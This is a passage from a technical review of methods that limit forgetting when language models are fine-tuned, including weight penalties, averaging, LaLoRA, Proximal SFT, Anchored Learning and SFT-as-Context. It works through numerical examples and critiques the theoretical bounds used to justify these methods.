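| Noisy instructions | Missing | Llama's MMLU 65.8% after clean training, 65.7–66.0% with noise | One model per mixture | Almost none |

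## Trials of remedies that keep the model close to the base model

A model can forget without memorising, so several groups have tried to limit forgetting directly by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model. Some limit changes in the weights, and others limit changes in the model's next-token probabilities.

### Penalties and averaging on Dolly

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the base models Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B on Dolly with two kinds of penalty. The plain penalty adds the squared size of the weights, ‖θ‖², to the training loss, much as weight decay does. The distance penalty adds the squared distance from the base weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖². They also averaged the weights of each penalised model with those of its base model:

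θ_avg = (1 − τ)θ₀ + τθ.

A τ of 0 gives the base model, and a τ of 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The result is a single model, unlike adapter ensembles, which average the outputs of several.

They measured learning with MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in which GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10.

| Training on Dolly | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
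| Plain penalty | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Distance penalty | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Plain penalty, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Distance penalty, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Both penalties raised the score of every model, and averaging raised it further in all six comparisons. Each gain is small for an 80-question test. If the difference between two models' ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the standard error of the average difference is 2/√80, or about 0.22 points, which is larger than most of the gains. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than any one score, although every comparison used the same 80 questions. Hao and colleagues did not average a model trained without a penalty, so the table can't show whether averaging makes the penalty unnecessary.

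The plain penalty did better than the distance penalty on Llama and Qwen but worse on Gemma. The Llama and Qwen results are some evidence against the idea that closeness to the base model is what helps, because the plain penalty pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

Training stopped early for all the models in the table. When Hao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on Dolly for more epochs, its MT-Bench score fell quickly. They attribute the fall to overfitting, but MT-Bench questions do not come from Dolly, so forgetting could also have contributed.

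They then compared Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench scores with its accuracy on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Among models without averaging, those with high MT-Bench scores had lost more accuracy on the other two benchmarks. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the base weights improved this trade-off, especially with τ above 0.5, which gives the fine-tuned weights the larger share. Moving the weights moderately back towards the base model therefore recovered general accuracy without making the model worse at following instructions.

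### Averaging as a weaker adapter

Hao and colleagues define both penalties on the model's own weights and not on an adapter's, so their results probably describe full fine-tuning. For a LoRA model, averaging takes a simpler form, because the two models differ only by the adapter:

(1 − τ)W₀ + τ(W₀ + (α/r)BA) = W₀ + τ(α/r)BA.

The average is the same model with its adapter scaled by a fraction τ. A developer can produce it after training by multiplying α by τ, which requires no general data, second model or extra computation at test time. Multiplying both A and B by τ would weaken the adapter too much, since (τB)(τA) = τ²BA. With τ = 0.7, that would leave 49% of the update instead of 70%.

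With LoRA, the distance penalty also becomes simpler, because the distance from the base weights is the size of (α/r)BA. The penalty therefore works much like weight decay.

Averaging can recover more when the adapter has done more damage, so it is more promising after aggressive training. Halving the strength of Xie and Alanwar's Alpaca adapter hardly changed the model's perplexity, so averaging would have gained very little in that case. A developer can try several values of τ on one general test and one test of the new task.

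### LaLoRA

Averaging shrinks every part of an adapter equally, even though some parts may do more damage than others. Sliwa and colleagues designed LaLoRA, a two-stage method that mainly limits how far training moves the weights that matter most to the model's existing abilities.

The first stage takes place before fine-tuning. LaLoRA runs a few general examples through the model and calculates how strongly the log-probability of the correct text responds to each adapter weight. The sensitivity of weight k is

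d_k = Σ_b (∂ log p(y_b | x_b)/∂w_k)²,

where the sum runs over batches of general examples, x_b is the input and y_b the correct output. As a substitute for the original pretraining data, Sliwa and colleagues took one batch of four examples from each of WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, or 12 examples in all.

The second stage is ordinary LoRA training with an added penalty:

L = L_task + (λ/2) Σ_k d_k(w_k − μ_k)².

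Here μ_k is the weight's starting value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is named after the Laplace approximation, which treats the general loss around the starting weights as a bowl. The squared gradient d_k estimates how sharply the bowl curves as weight k changes. This diagonal version ignores interactions between weights, but a version that included some of them did no better.

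Suppose that the general examples give gradients of 3 and 1 for two weights that both start at zero. Their sensitivities are then 9 and 1. Suppose also that the new task requires only that the two changes add up to 1. With λ = 1, moving each weight by 0.5 costs

½(9 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25) = 1.25.

The cheapest solution moves the sensitive weight by 0.1 and the other by 0.9, at a cost of

½(9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) = 0.45.

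The model learns the task equally well with about a third of the estimated damage. A uniform penalty, which ignores sensitivity, would favour the equal split.

The penalty seems to restrain only B. Because B starts at zero, every weight in A has zero sensitivity in the first stage. Sliwa and colleagues counted 2,752,512 adapter weights with zero sensitivity, exactly the number of weights in their A matrices. Those weights moved slightly more with LaLoRA (0.025 on average) than with ordinary LoRA (0.020). The most sensitive tenth of the adapter's weights moved by only 0.00013 with LaLoRA, compared with 0.0145 with ordinary LoRA.

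#### Learning and forgetting

Sliwa and colleagues tested LaLoRA in the same setting as Flat-LoRA. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and averaged general accuracy over the same three tests. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. The λ values for the two methods are on different scales.

| Method | λ | General accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0 | 60.9 ± 0.9% | 24.8 ± 0.7% |
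| LaLoRA | 10 | 63.5 ± 0.4% | 25.3 ± 2.3% |
| | 10³ | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 24.0 ± 1.7% |
| | 10⁵ | 65.7 ± 0.3% | 24.9 ± 0.9% |
| | 10⁶ | 65.9 ± 0.1% | 22.3 ± 0.9% |
| Uniform penalty | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 63.3 ± 0.4% | 24.8 ± 1.4% |
| | 10⁻³ | 64.5 ± 0.1% | 22.6 ± 2.2% |
| | 0.1 | 65.7 ± 0.0% | 18.4 ± 3.6% |

General accuracy levels off near 66% under the strongest penalties, which is probably close to the base model's score. If so, ordinary LoRA lost about five points. LaLoRA recovered four of them at λ = 10³, which Sliwa and colleagues chose using validation data, with no clear loss on GSM8K. The uniform penalty could preserve as much general accuracy, but GSM8K accuracy then fell by about six points.

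Using each weight's sensitivity to set the penalty, as LaLoRA does, did not always help. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a uniform penalty gave 65.7% general accuracy and 7.6% task accuracy, compared with 65.9% and 6.6% for LaLoRA's strongest setting and 58.8% and 7.8% for ordinary LoRA. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, LaLoRA had higher general accuracy than ordinary LoRA (70.6% versus 61.6%) and higher GSM8K accuracy (40.9% versus 34.9%).

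A penalty that improves accuracy on the new task suggests that training without it was too aggressive. Sliwa and colleagues tried three combinations of learning rate and batch size and chose one with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, based only on GSM8K accuracy. Ordinary LoRA on the 8B model reached its best GSM8K accuracy at epoch 7, when it had lost about 5.4 points of general accuracy. Training continued for eight more epochs. Stopping earlier or using a lower learning rate could have achieved part of LaLoRA's benefit.

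The examples in the first stage also came from the three tests that measured forgetting. To check whether LaLoRA's protection carried over to other tests, Sliwa and colleagues took examples from one test at a time. Examples from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone reduced forgetting on all three tests, including the two that had supplied no examples. However, all three are multiple-choice tests of common sense or school science, and the study did not include MMLU.

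LaLoRA needs little extra computation once a developer has a few suitable general examples. The first stage took less than a second per dataset, and the penalty made each training step less than 1% longer. The developer must also store the adapter's starting weights and sensitivities during training, but the finished adapter runs at the usual speed.

### Limiting changes in the output

Two models can be close in their weights and still behave differently. Other remedies therefore limit changes in output probabilities, which researchers usually measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

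KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)).

The sum runs over every possible next token t, and the divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence of the base model from the fine-tuned model is about 0.51, so the order matters.

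The simplest remedy adds this divergence from the base model to the training loss. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried it on two chat models and found that it preserved no more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the models only on the fine-tuning examples, where it works against the learning that the developer wants. It does not directly constrain the model's answers to exam questions.

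### Proximal SFT

Zhu, Xie and colleagues instead limit how much the model changes from a recent snapshot of itself. They adapted the idea from proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method. For each token of a training response, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability under the snapshot. Proximal SFT maximises the average of

min(ρ, 1 + ε).

Once a token's probability has risen by more than the fraction ε, training stops pushing it up until the next snapshot. With ε = 0.28, a token that starts at 10% can rise to about 12.8% before its gradient disappears. After a new snapshot, the limit moves to 16.4%. At this pace, it takes nine snapshots to reach 90%. The main experiments used a new snapshot every eight steps.

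Proximal SFT mainly slows the learning of improbable tokens, because a token that already has an 80% probability never reaches its limit. In mathematics data with long reasoning, these improbable tokens were often words such as "wait" and "alternatively". De la Fuente and Conmy preserved accuracy in a similar way when they excluded the least likely tokens from the loss. With Proximal SFT, the model still learns such tokens, but over more steps.

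The main experiment fully fine-tuned two chat models on long mathematics solutions. The first column of scores is the average of six mathematics tests.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 37.98% | 54.99% | 73.94% |
| | Ordinary | 47.99% | 58.98% | 54.42% |
| | With KL penalty | 47.08% | 58.35% | 55.44% |
| | Proximal SFT | 46.98% | 59.18% | 73.03% |
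| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 20.11% | 43.70% | 78.10% |
| | Ordinary | 36.80% | 50.29% | 33.45% |
| | With KL penalty | 34.51% | 47.02% | 34.19% |
| | Proximal SFT | 35.93% | 56.58% | 69.75% |

Proximal SFT scored about one point lower in mathematics and prevented most of the loss in instruction following. Starting with a period of ordinary fine-tuning eliminated the mathematics deficit, but IFEval scores then fell to 55.07% for Qwen and 33.08% for Llama.

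Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on text-only mathematics lowered the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a chat model that also accepts images, from 63.10% to 45.39%. Proximal SFT lowered it only to 62.44%. Unfinished or badly formatted answers may explain part of the drop from ordinary fine-tuning, because the same training lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, by only about 7 points.

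The learning rate explains much of Proximal SFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Lowering the rate for ordinary fine-tuning from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised Qwen's IFEval score from 54.42% to 68.87%, about three quarters of the improvement from Proximal SFT. It also raised the TruthfulQA score from 63.14% to 66.54%, close to the 67.16% from Proximal SFT. The lower rate reduced scores on each of two competition mathematics tests by less than one point.

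The snapshot also has to be updated during training. A fixed snapshot preserves the original model well because it prevents most of the learning. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues kept the original model as the snapshot throughout, Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only from 11.25% to 13.02%. With a new snapshot every four steps, it reached 22.50%.

A test on UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with preferred responses, is closer to training on Alpaca or Dolly. Qwen3-4B-Base learned more slowly with Proximal SFT than with ordinary fine-tuning. With Proximal SFT, it won 11.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, after five epochs and 17.4% after ten, compared with 17.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The five-epoch model largely kept its accuracy on general tests, including MMLU, but longer training led to somewhat greater losses.

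Proximal SFT needs no general data and adds nothing at test time. Training requires an extra pass through the model to get the snapshot's probability for each target token. All these results come from full fine-tuning, so how well it works with LoRA is unknown.

### Anchored Learning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, also used a moving target. Their method, Anchored Learning, needs a model that has already gone through ordinary fine-tuning:

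1. Fine-tune a copy of the starting model in the usual way and freeze it.
2. Return to the starting model and mix its output scores with those of the frozen copy, half and half.
3. Train the model to match the mixture on the fine-tuning data.
4. Make a new mixture from the updated model and the frozen copy, and repeat.

Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that each target is only a limited KL divergence from the current model. If p is the current model, s the frozen copy, and the mixture gives the copy's probabilities a share α, then

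KL((1 − α)p + αs ‖ p) ≤ α·KL(s ‖ p).

They found that the model learned more but also forgot more when they mixed probabilities, as in this formula, than when they mixed the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. They therefore used the scores in their main experiments.

The trial fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems. General ability is the average score on MMLU-Pro, four programming tests and Countdown, a number puzzle. Each table cell gives iGSM accuracy, then this average.

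| Model size | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate | Anchored Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 14.4 / 45.2 | 95.4 / 37.4 | 95.0 / 39.5 |
| 3 billion | 18.4 / 57.1 | 93.0 / 49.6 | 93.6 / 53.3 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 / 67.4 | 97.0 / 59.2 | 96.8 / 61.6 |

Anchored Learning preserved 2 to 4 points more general accuracy than a low learning rate, with almost no difference in how much the models learned. After training on iGSM, the 3B model still lost 3.8 points and the other two sizes lost 5.7 and 5.8, although the abstract describes the loss as under 5%. After training on medical calculations, the 3B model lost about 6 points.

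The learning rate again made a larger difference than Anchored Learning. With ordinary fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵, the 3B model reached 100% on iGSM, but its general average fell to 1.7%. Reducing the rate to 10⁻⁶ raised the average to 49.6%, and Anchored Learning added another 3.7 points. Part of the drop at 10⁻⁵ probably occurred because the model failed to give readable answers, since its MMLU-Pro score of 3.1% was far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

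A fixed KL penalty did worse than either remedy. The 3B model trained with it scored 60.6% on iGSM and 10.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 93.6% and 37.7% with Anchored Learning.

The evidence for Anchored Learning is stronger on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It reached 99.4% on iGSM, compared with 64.8% for training at the low learning rate, and preserved slightly more general accuracy. Longer training at the low rate might have narrowed the gap on iGSM.

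Wang, Sun and colleagues also trained the 3B Qwen model to follow precise instructions, a task closer to ordinary instruction data. The loss of general accuracy was much smaller. Ordinary fine-tuning raised IFEval from 39.8% to 69.4% and lowered the general average by 5.5 points. Anchored Learning roughly halved that loss, to 2.9 points, but its IFEval score was about 4 points lower, at 65.2%.

The proof does not fully explain why the method works. If the model matched its target perfectly in each of the five rounds, its final output scores on the training prompts would be 1/32 from the starting model and 31/32 from the frozen copy. On those prompts, it would then be nearly identical to a model that had lost almost all its general ability on iGSM. The benefit must therefore come from changes on other prompts, from the more gradual path to the solution, or from rounds that ended before the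 model fully matched its target.

Anchored Learning needs no general data, but it requires a separately fine-tuned copy of the model. Its repeated training takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model runs at its normal speed.

### Keeping the parent model in use

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) use the fine-tuned model unchanged, alongside the original model from which it was trained. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The original model then receives the question, that answer and a fixed instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response.

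Tang and colleagues tested 19 pairs of models specialised in mathematics, programming or estimating the nutritional content of meals. All the parent models were chat models. The table shows averages over the pairs in each field.

| Field | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned model | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| | IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
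| Programming | LiveCodeBench, recent coding problems | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| | SQuAD2.0, questions about a passage | 86.1% | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| Nutrition | Recognising that a request is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

The combination scored about two points lower than the fine-tuned models on their specialist tests in mathematics and programming, but recovered most of the abilities they had lost in fine-tuning. In the nutrition experiment, the parent models' average error was 18.4 when they were given the fine-tuned models' answers and 36.6 when they were given their own first answers, so a second attempt at each question does not explain the improvement.

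On mathematics questions with strict formatting rules, the method gave a correct answer in the required format 30.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the two models' responses would have achieved this 27.2% of the time. The method did better because the parent could keep a correct solution and repair its format. Small parents were less reliable at this, and a 7B parent often returned only the final answer without the words or sections that the question required.

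Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the three nutrition models and did not test adapters of their own, but LoRA suits the method well. One copy of the base weights could produce both answers, with the adapter switched on for the first and off for the second. This works only if the developer has not merged the adapter into the base weights and the base model can follow the instruction, which a raw pretrained model may not do.

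The extra time at test time depends on answer length. In mathematics and programming, the first response contained long reasoning, and the second had at most 13% as many tokens. For Alpaca-style answers of a few sentences, the second response would probably be about as long as the first, roughly doubling the amount of text generated.

The study did not include MMLU, where a wrong letter from the fine-tuned model could cause the parent to miss a question it would have answered correctly alone. Tang and colleagues saw a similar problem with safety. They paired seven chat models with versions that other developers had altered to remove refusals. The parents complied with 17.4% of harmful requests on average and the altered models with 71.1%. When the parents first received the altered models' answers, they complied with 62.3%.

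## What the proofs cover

Several remedies for lost accuracy come with proofs. A proof supports a remedy only if its assumptions fit LoRA fine-tuning and its conclusion concerns accuracy on general tests such as MMLU. Most available proofs concern the generalisation gap instead.

### Stability and the LoRA Dropout bound

LoRA Dropout randomly masks adapter weights, and Lin and colleagues base their theory of it on stability. A training method is stable if removing one example from the training set hardly changes the model's loss on that example. Suppose the loss on a response is 0.4 after training on a dataset that includes it, and 1.3 after training on the same dataset without it. The difference of 0.9 measures how much the low loss depended on training on that response.

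Lin and colleagues use pointwise hypothesis stability, which sets an upper limit, β, on the average of these differences over random training sets and random choices of the removed example. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) defines a stricter version, uniform stability, which limits the difference for every training set and every test example.

The LoRA Dropout bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

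R ≤ R̂ + √{[C² + 24Cη²/(Λ_min + 2λ(2p − p²))] / (2nδ)}.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Expected loss on a new example from the training distribution |
| R̂ | Average loss on the training examples |
| n | Number of training examples |
| δ | Probability with which the bound may fail |
| C | Largest possible difference between two loss values |
| η | Largest change in loss per unit of movement in the weights |
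| Λ_min | Smallest curvature of the training loss at the solution, in any direction |
| λ | Strength of a penalty on the update |
| p | Probability that a mask removes a given input or output |

The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the masks with a penalty. Let dᵢ be 1 if the masks remove entry i of the update and 0 if they keep it. The penalty is λ times the expected value of Σᵢ dᵢ²(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ − θᵢ⁰ is the change in weight i. Since dᵢ is 1 with probability 2p − p², the penalty equals λ(2p − p²)‖θ − θ⁰‖².
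2. Limit the effect of one example. The penalty adds 2λ(2p − p²) to the curvature in every direction. If the total curvature is at least c, removing one of n examples moves the solution by at most 2η/(cn), so the loss on that example changes by at most 2η²/(cn). This is β.
3. Insert β into a general theorem from 2002, by Bousquet and Elisseeff, that turns stability into a limit on the generalisation gap.

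After the first step, the masks have disappeared and the proof analyses an ordinary squared penalty on the distance from the base model.

If the smallest curvature is zero, which is realistic for a model with far more weights than training examples, the stability term is 12Cη²/[λ(2p − p²)]. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises 2p − p² from 0.19 to 0.75, which cuts the term by a factor of about 3.9. Making λ 3.9 times as large has the same effect, so the theory gives no reason to prefer masks to a penalty.

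The link between the penalty and the real training method is also weak. Lin and colleagues derive the penalty from a constraint that the expected squared size of the removed entries is zero. Since any entry may be removed, only an update of zero meets this constraint. They relax the constraint by choosing an arbitrary λ, but the loss that LoRA Dropout minimises contains no λ. For example, at p = 1 the masks remove the whole adapter and the model learns nothing. Removing a training example therefore changes nothing, yet the formula still gives a positive stability term.

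Even for the penalised problem, the bound can be too loose to use. Suppose C and η are both 1, λ is 0.001, δ is 0.05 and n is 51,000, as in the cleaned Alpaca dataset. The bound then limits the generalisation gap to 3.5 at p = 0.1 and to 1.8 at p = 0.5. Since no two losses can differ by more than 1 in this example, neither limit rules out any possible gap. Without dropout and with zero curvature, the limit is infinite. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary LoRA has the highest risk of overfitting, but a high upper limit doesn't mean that the gap is large.

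The proof also assumes that training reaches a minimum and that removing one example changes the solution only slightly. *FedLoDrop* (2025), which applies the same analysis to adapters trained across several devices, acknowledges that there may be theoretical gaps because language model training is non-convex.

#### The theorem on averaging masked models

Lin and colleagues also prove that averaging the outputs of several masked models gives a loss no higher than the models' average loss. Suppose one masked model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. Their losses are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. Averaging the two probabilities gives 50%, for a loss of 0.69.

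This result holds for any set of questions, including MMLU. But it compares the average only with the masked copies that went into it, and those may all be worse than an ordinary adapter or the base model. The result is also about loss, and a lower average loss does not guarantee more correct answers.

#### Why the main bound does not predict MMLU

For an adapter trained on Alpaca, R is the expected loss on new Alpaca examples. The bound therefore doesn't cover accuracy on MMLU, which can fall whether or not there is a generalisation gap on Alpaca.

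Other bounds for LoRA also apply only to new examples of the same type as the training data. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that, for adapters with a random factor, the generalization gap grows at most in proportion to √r/√N, up to logarithmic factors, where r is the rank and N is the number of training examples. It also constructs a case in which the gap grows at this rate. Quadrupling the rank would double the bound, and moving from Alpaca's 52,000 examples to Dolly's 15,000 would raise it by about 86%. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) likewise assumes that the fine-tuning examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

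### Adding distribution mismatch

The standard way to include a mismatch between training and test data is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to work for a new user. For any model h in a given class of models,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + J.

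Here ε_S is the error rate on the source, where the training data comes from, and ε_T is the error rate on the target, where the model will be tested. The other two terms describe the pair of domains:

- The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. It lies between 0 and 2.
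- The joint error J is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single model in the class can reach.

If the source error is 10%, half the divergence is 40 points and the joint error is 15 points, the target error is at most 65%. Ben-David and colleagues proved the bound for questions with two possible answers. Guessing gives an error of 50% on such questions, so a bound of 65% would be useless.

For a model fine-tuned on Alpaca and tested on MMLU, the class would contain every model the adapter can produce. A large joint error would mean no adapter setting is good at both Alpaca and MMLU. A large divergence would mean two adapters can behave alike on Alpaca prompts but differently on exam questions. This seems likely, because the two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart. If one adapter changed only the answers to exam questions and another changed nothing, half the divergence would be close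 to 1 and the bound would allow any error rate.

The bound has a more basic problem as an explanation of the benchmark drop, because its limit on MMLU error is lower for the fine-tuned model than for the base model. The divergence and the joint error depend on the domains and the class of models, so fine-tuning doesn't change them. It changes only the source error, which it lowers. The bound was meant for a model that learns everything from the source, and it doesn't account for what a language model learned in pretraining.

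Part of the proof shows that a model's accuracy on MMLU cannot fall by more than the share of questions on which its answers change. That share is at most the share of source prompts on which its answers change, plus half the divergence. Running both models on MMLU and counting the changed answers is simpler, but even such a count can be far above the drop in accuracy, as it was on ARC-Challenge in Kalajdzievski's OpenOrca run.

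Ben-David and colleagues also considered training on a mixture of source and target examples. If target examples have a share α of the weight in the training loss, the mismatch terms shrink to (1 − α)(½d + J). *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on adapting robot models to a particular machine, uses this result as a structural analogy and notes that further training changes only what the model trains on and does not shrink the divergence.

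The same reasoning applies to replay, which mixes in general text instead of target examples. A 1% share would reduce the mismatch terms by only 1%, but Bethune and colleagues found that mixing in 1% of pretraining data prevented most forgetting. The bound's worst case is therefore much worse than the measured results.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that making two domains' inputs look alike cannot supply labels that the source data lacks. For example, rewriting Alpaca as multiple-choice questions could reduce a format mismatch, but it would add no knowledge of law or medicine.

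### Dropout in a short training run

The LoRA Dropout proof treats the masks as if they had already averaged out into a penalty. Huang and Balestriero (2024), in *ALLoRA*, argue that this takes more steps than fine-tuning usually has. They analyse a linear model with dropout on the rank dimension, between the adapter's two matrices. If q is the probability of keeping each value and the software divides the kept values by q, the expected loss is

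E[L] = L₀ + [(1 − q)/q]·Σₖ‖oₖ‖².

L₀ is the loss without dropout, and oₖ is the part of the adapter's output on the training inputs that passes through its k-th rank dimension.

Suppose the base model's prediction is 2 too low and a rank-1 adapter adds 1. The squared loss without dropout is 1. With 50% dropout, the adapter's output is either 0, for a loss of 4, or 2, for a loss of 0. The average loss is 2, which is the original 1 plus a penalty of 1. No single draw gives a loss of 2, so the penalty appears only in the average over many draws.

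Huang and Balestriero prove that the average loss over N draws differs from its expected value, on average, by at most the standard deviation divided by √N. In the example, the standard deviation is 2, so this bound is 1 after four draws, which is as large as the whole penalty, and 0.1 after 400.

An epoch on Alpaca may take only about 400 steps, but each step can draw many masks. Standard LoRA software uses a separate mask for every token, so a batch of 128 responses with 50 tokens each uses 6,400 masks. If every token were like the example, the error would be at most 0.025 within a single step. The argument is stronger against LoRA Dropout, which uses four masks per batch. In both cases, the calculation is only a rough guide, because the proof holds the weights fixed, while training changes them at every step.

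Huang and Balestriero also trained the small model Qwen2-0.5B to predict occupations from short descriptions, with dropout rates from 0 to 40%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dropout rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 epochs | 77.92 | 77.96 | 77.68 | 77.44 | 77.22 |
| After 10 epochs | 78.00 | 79.95 | 80.50 | 80.77 | 80.65 |
| At the best epoch | 79.81 | 80.27 | 80.54 | 80.78 | 80.65 |
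| Best epoch | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

High dropout lowered accuracy by up to 0.7 points in a short run and raised it by almost 3 points in a long one, which fits their argument. But slower learning would produce the same pattern even if the masks averaged out perfectly, because any penalty slows the fit. Early stopping also achieved much of the benefit. Without dropout, accuracy was 1.8 points higher at epoch 6 than at epoch 10, about two thirds of the gain from 20% dropout by epoch 10.

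Dropout at the low rates developers commonly use makes little difference to accuracy in short training. Huang and Balestriero's method removes the dropout masks and adjusts the learning rate for each row of the update. When they added 5% dropout back in two-epoch runs on nine combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy changed by 0.06 points.

The formula also has a consequence for forgetting that the paper does not discuss. The dropout penalty depends on the adapter's output for the training inputs. If part of the adapter outputs zero on Alpaca prompts but is active on exam questions, it adds nothing to the penalty, however much it lowers MMLU accuracy. A squared penalty on the update itself would shrink that part too, so the two penalties are not interchangeable for preserving general benchmark accuracy.

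### Penalties and averaging in a linear model

Hao and colleagues, who tested penalties and weight averaging on Dolly, also developed a theory that covers both the new task and the old one. In the smallest possible case, the model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The base weights are (1, 1), and the only fine-tuning example has input (1, 1) and correct answer 4.

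The base model predicts 2. The smallest change that fits the example exactly gives the weights (2, 2), which predict 4. On a general test with the input (0, 1) and the correct answer 1, the base model answers 1, but the fine-tuned model answers 2.

| Weights | Prediction for the training example (correct: 4) | Prediction for the general test (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
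| Smallest exact fit, (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Half the update, (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Another exact fit, (3, 1) | 4 | 1 |

Halving the update halves the error on the general test, from 1 to 0.5, but leaves an error of 1 on the training example. Averaging the base and fine-tuned weights equally does this. So does minimising

(prediction − 4)² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

with λ = 2, where θ₀ stands for the base weights.

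The example also shows how a model can forget without overfitting. Suppose all inputs in the new task lie along the direction (1, 1) and the weights (2, 2) give the right answer to each. The fine-tuned model then has no generalisation gap but still fails the general test.

Staying close to the base model is not always the best way to protect general accuracy. The weights (3, 1) fit the training example exactly and leave the general test unharmed, although they are further from the base weights than (2, 2). A uniform penalty would never choose (3, 1), but a penalty that protects the second weight more strongly would move the solution towards it. LaLoRA gives this stronger protection to weights that matter to general examples.

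#### Bias and variance

The full theory concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Hao and colleagues make the following assumptions:

- The correct weights for the old and new tasks share a common part and differ by random amounts.
- The base model fits the old task's training data exactly, with the smallest possible weights.
- A few input directions vary a lot and many vary a little. The old task's inputs vary in far more directions than there are examples, while the new task's inputs vary in only somewhat more.
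- The answers in the fine-tuning data contain a significant amount of noise.

Under the third assumption, the base model can fit its training noise almost harmlessly, because the noise spreads over a huge number of directions that rarely matter. Fine-tuning has fewer directions available, so fitting noise does more harm.

An error on the new task then has two main sources. Bias is what the model gets wrong because it has not moved far enough from the base model, and variance is what it gets wrong because it has fitted noise. In a single direction that matters equally to both tasks, let b be the base model's squared error on the new task and v the squared error from fitted noise. If averaging keeps a fraction τ of the update, the errors are approximately

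new task: b(1 − τ)² + vτ²
old task: (b + v)τ².

The next table uses b = 4 and v = 1.

| Share of the update kept (τ) | Error on new task | Error on old task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Reducing τ from 1 to 0.8 helps on both tasks because the model loses more noise than useful information. Reducing it below 0.8 still improves the old task but worsens the new one. Averaging can therefore improve both tasks at once, but only when there is noise. If v were zero, the full update would always be best for the new task but would still leave an error of 4 on the old one. In this example, real differences between the tasks cause four fifths of the forgetting, and fitted noise causes one fifth. These proportions come from the chosen numbers, and nobody has measured b and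 v for Alpaca or Dolly.

#### What the theorem compares

A key quantity in the theorem is the penalty strength

λ′ = σ²/(nζ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the fine-tuning data, n is the number of examples and ζ measures how much the new task's weights differ from the common part. Noisier or smaller datasets call for a stronger penalty, and larger differences between tasks call for a weaker one. With high probability, three results hold:

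1. Any penalty up to 2λ′ lowers the error on the new task compared with an exact fit.
2. Averaging a model trained with such a penalty with the base model lowers the sum of the two tasks' errors further, if τ is not too small.
3. If the penalty is weaker than λ′, averaging also lowers the error on the new task.

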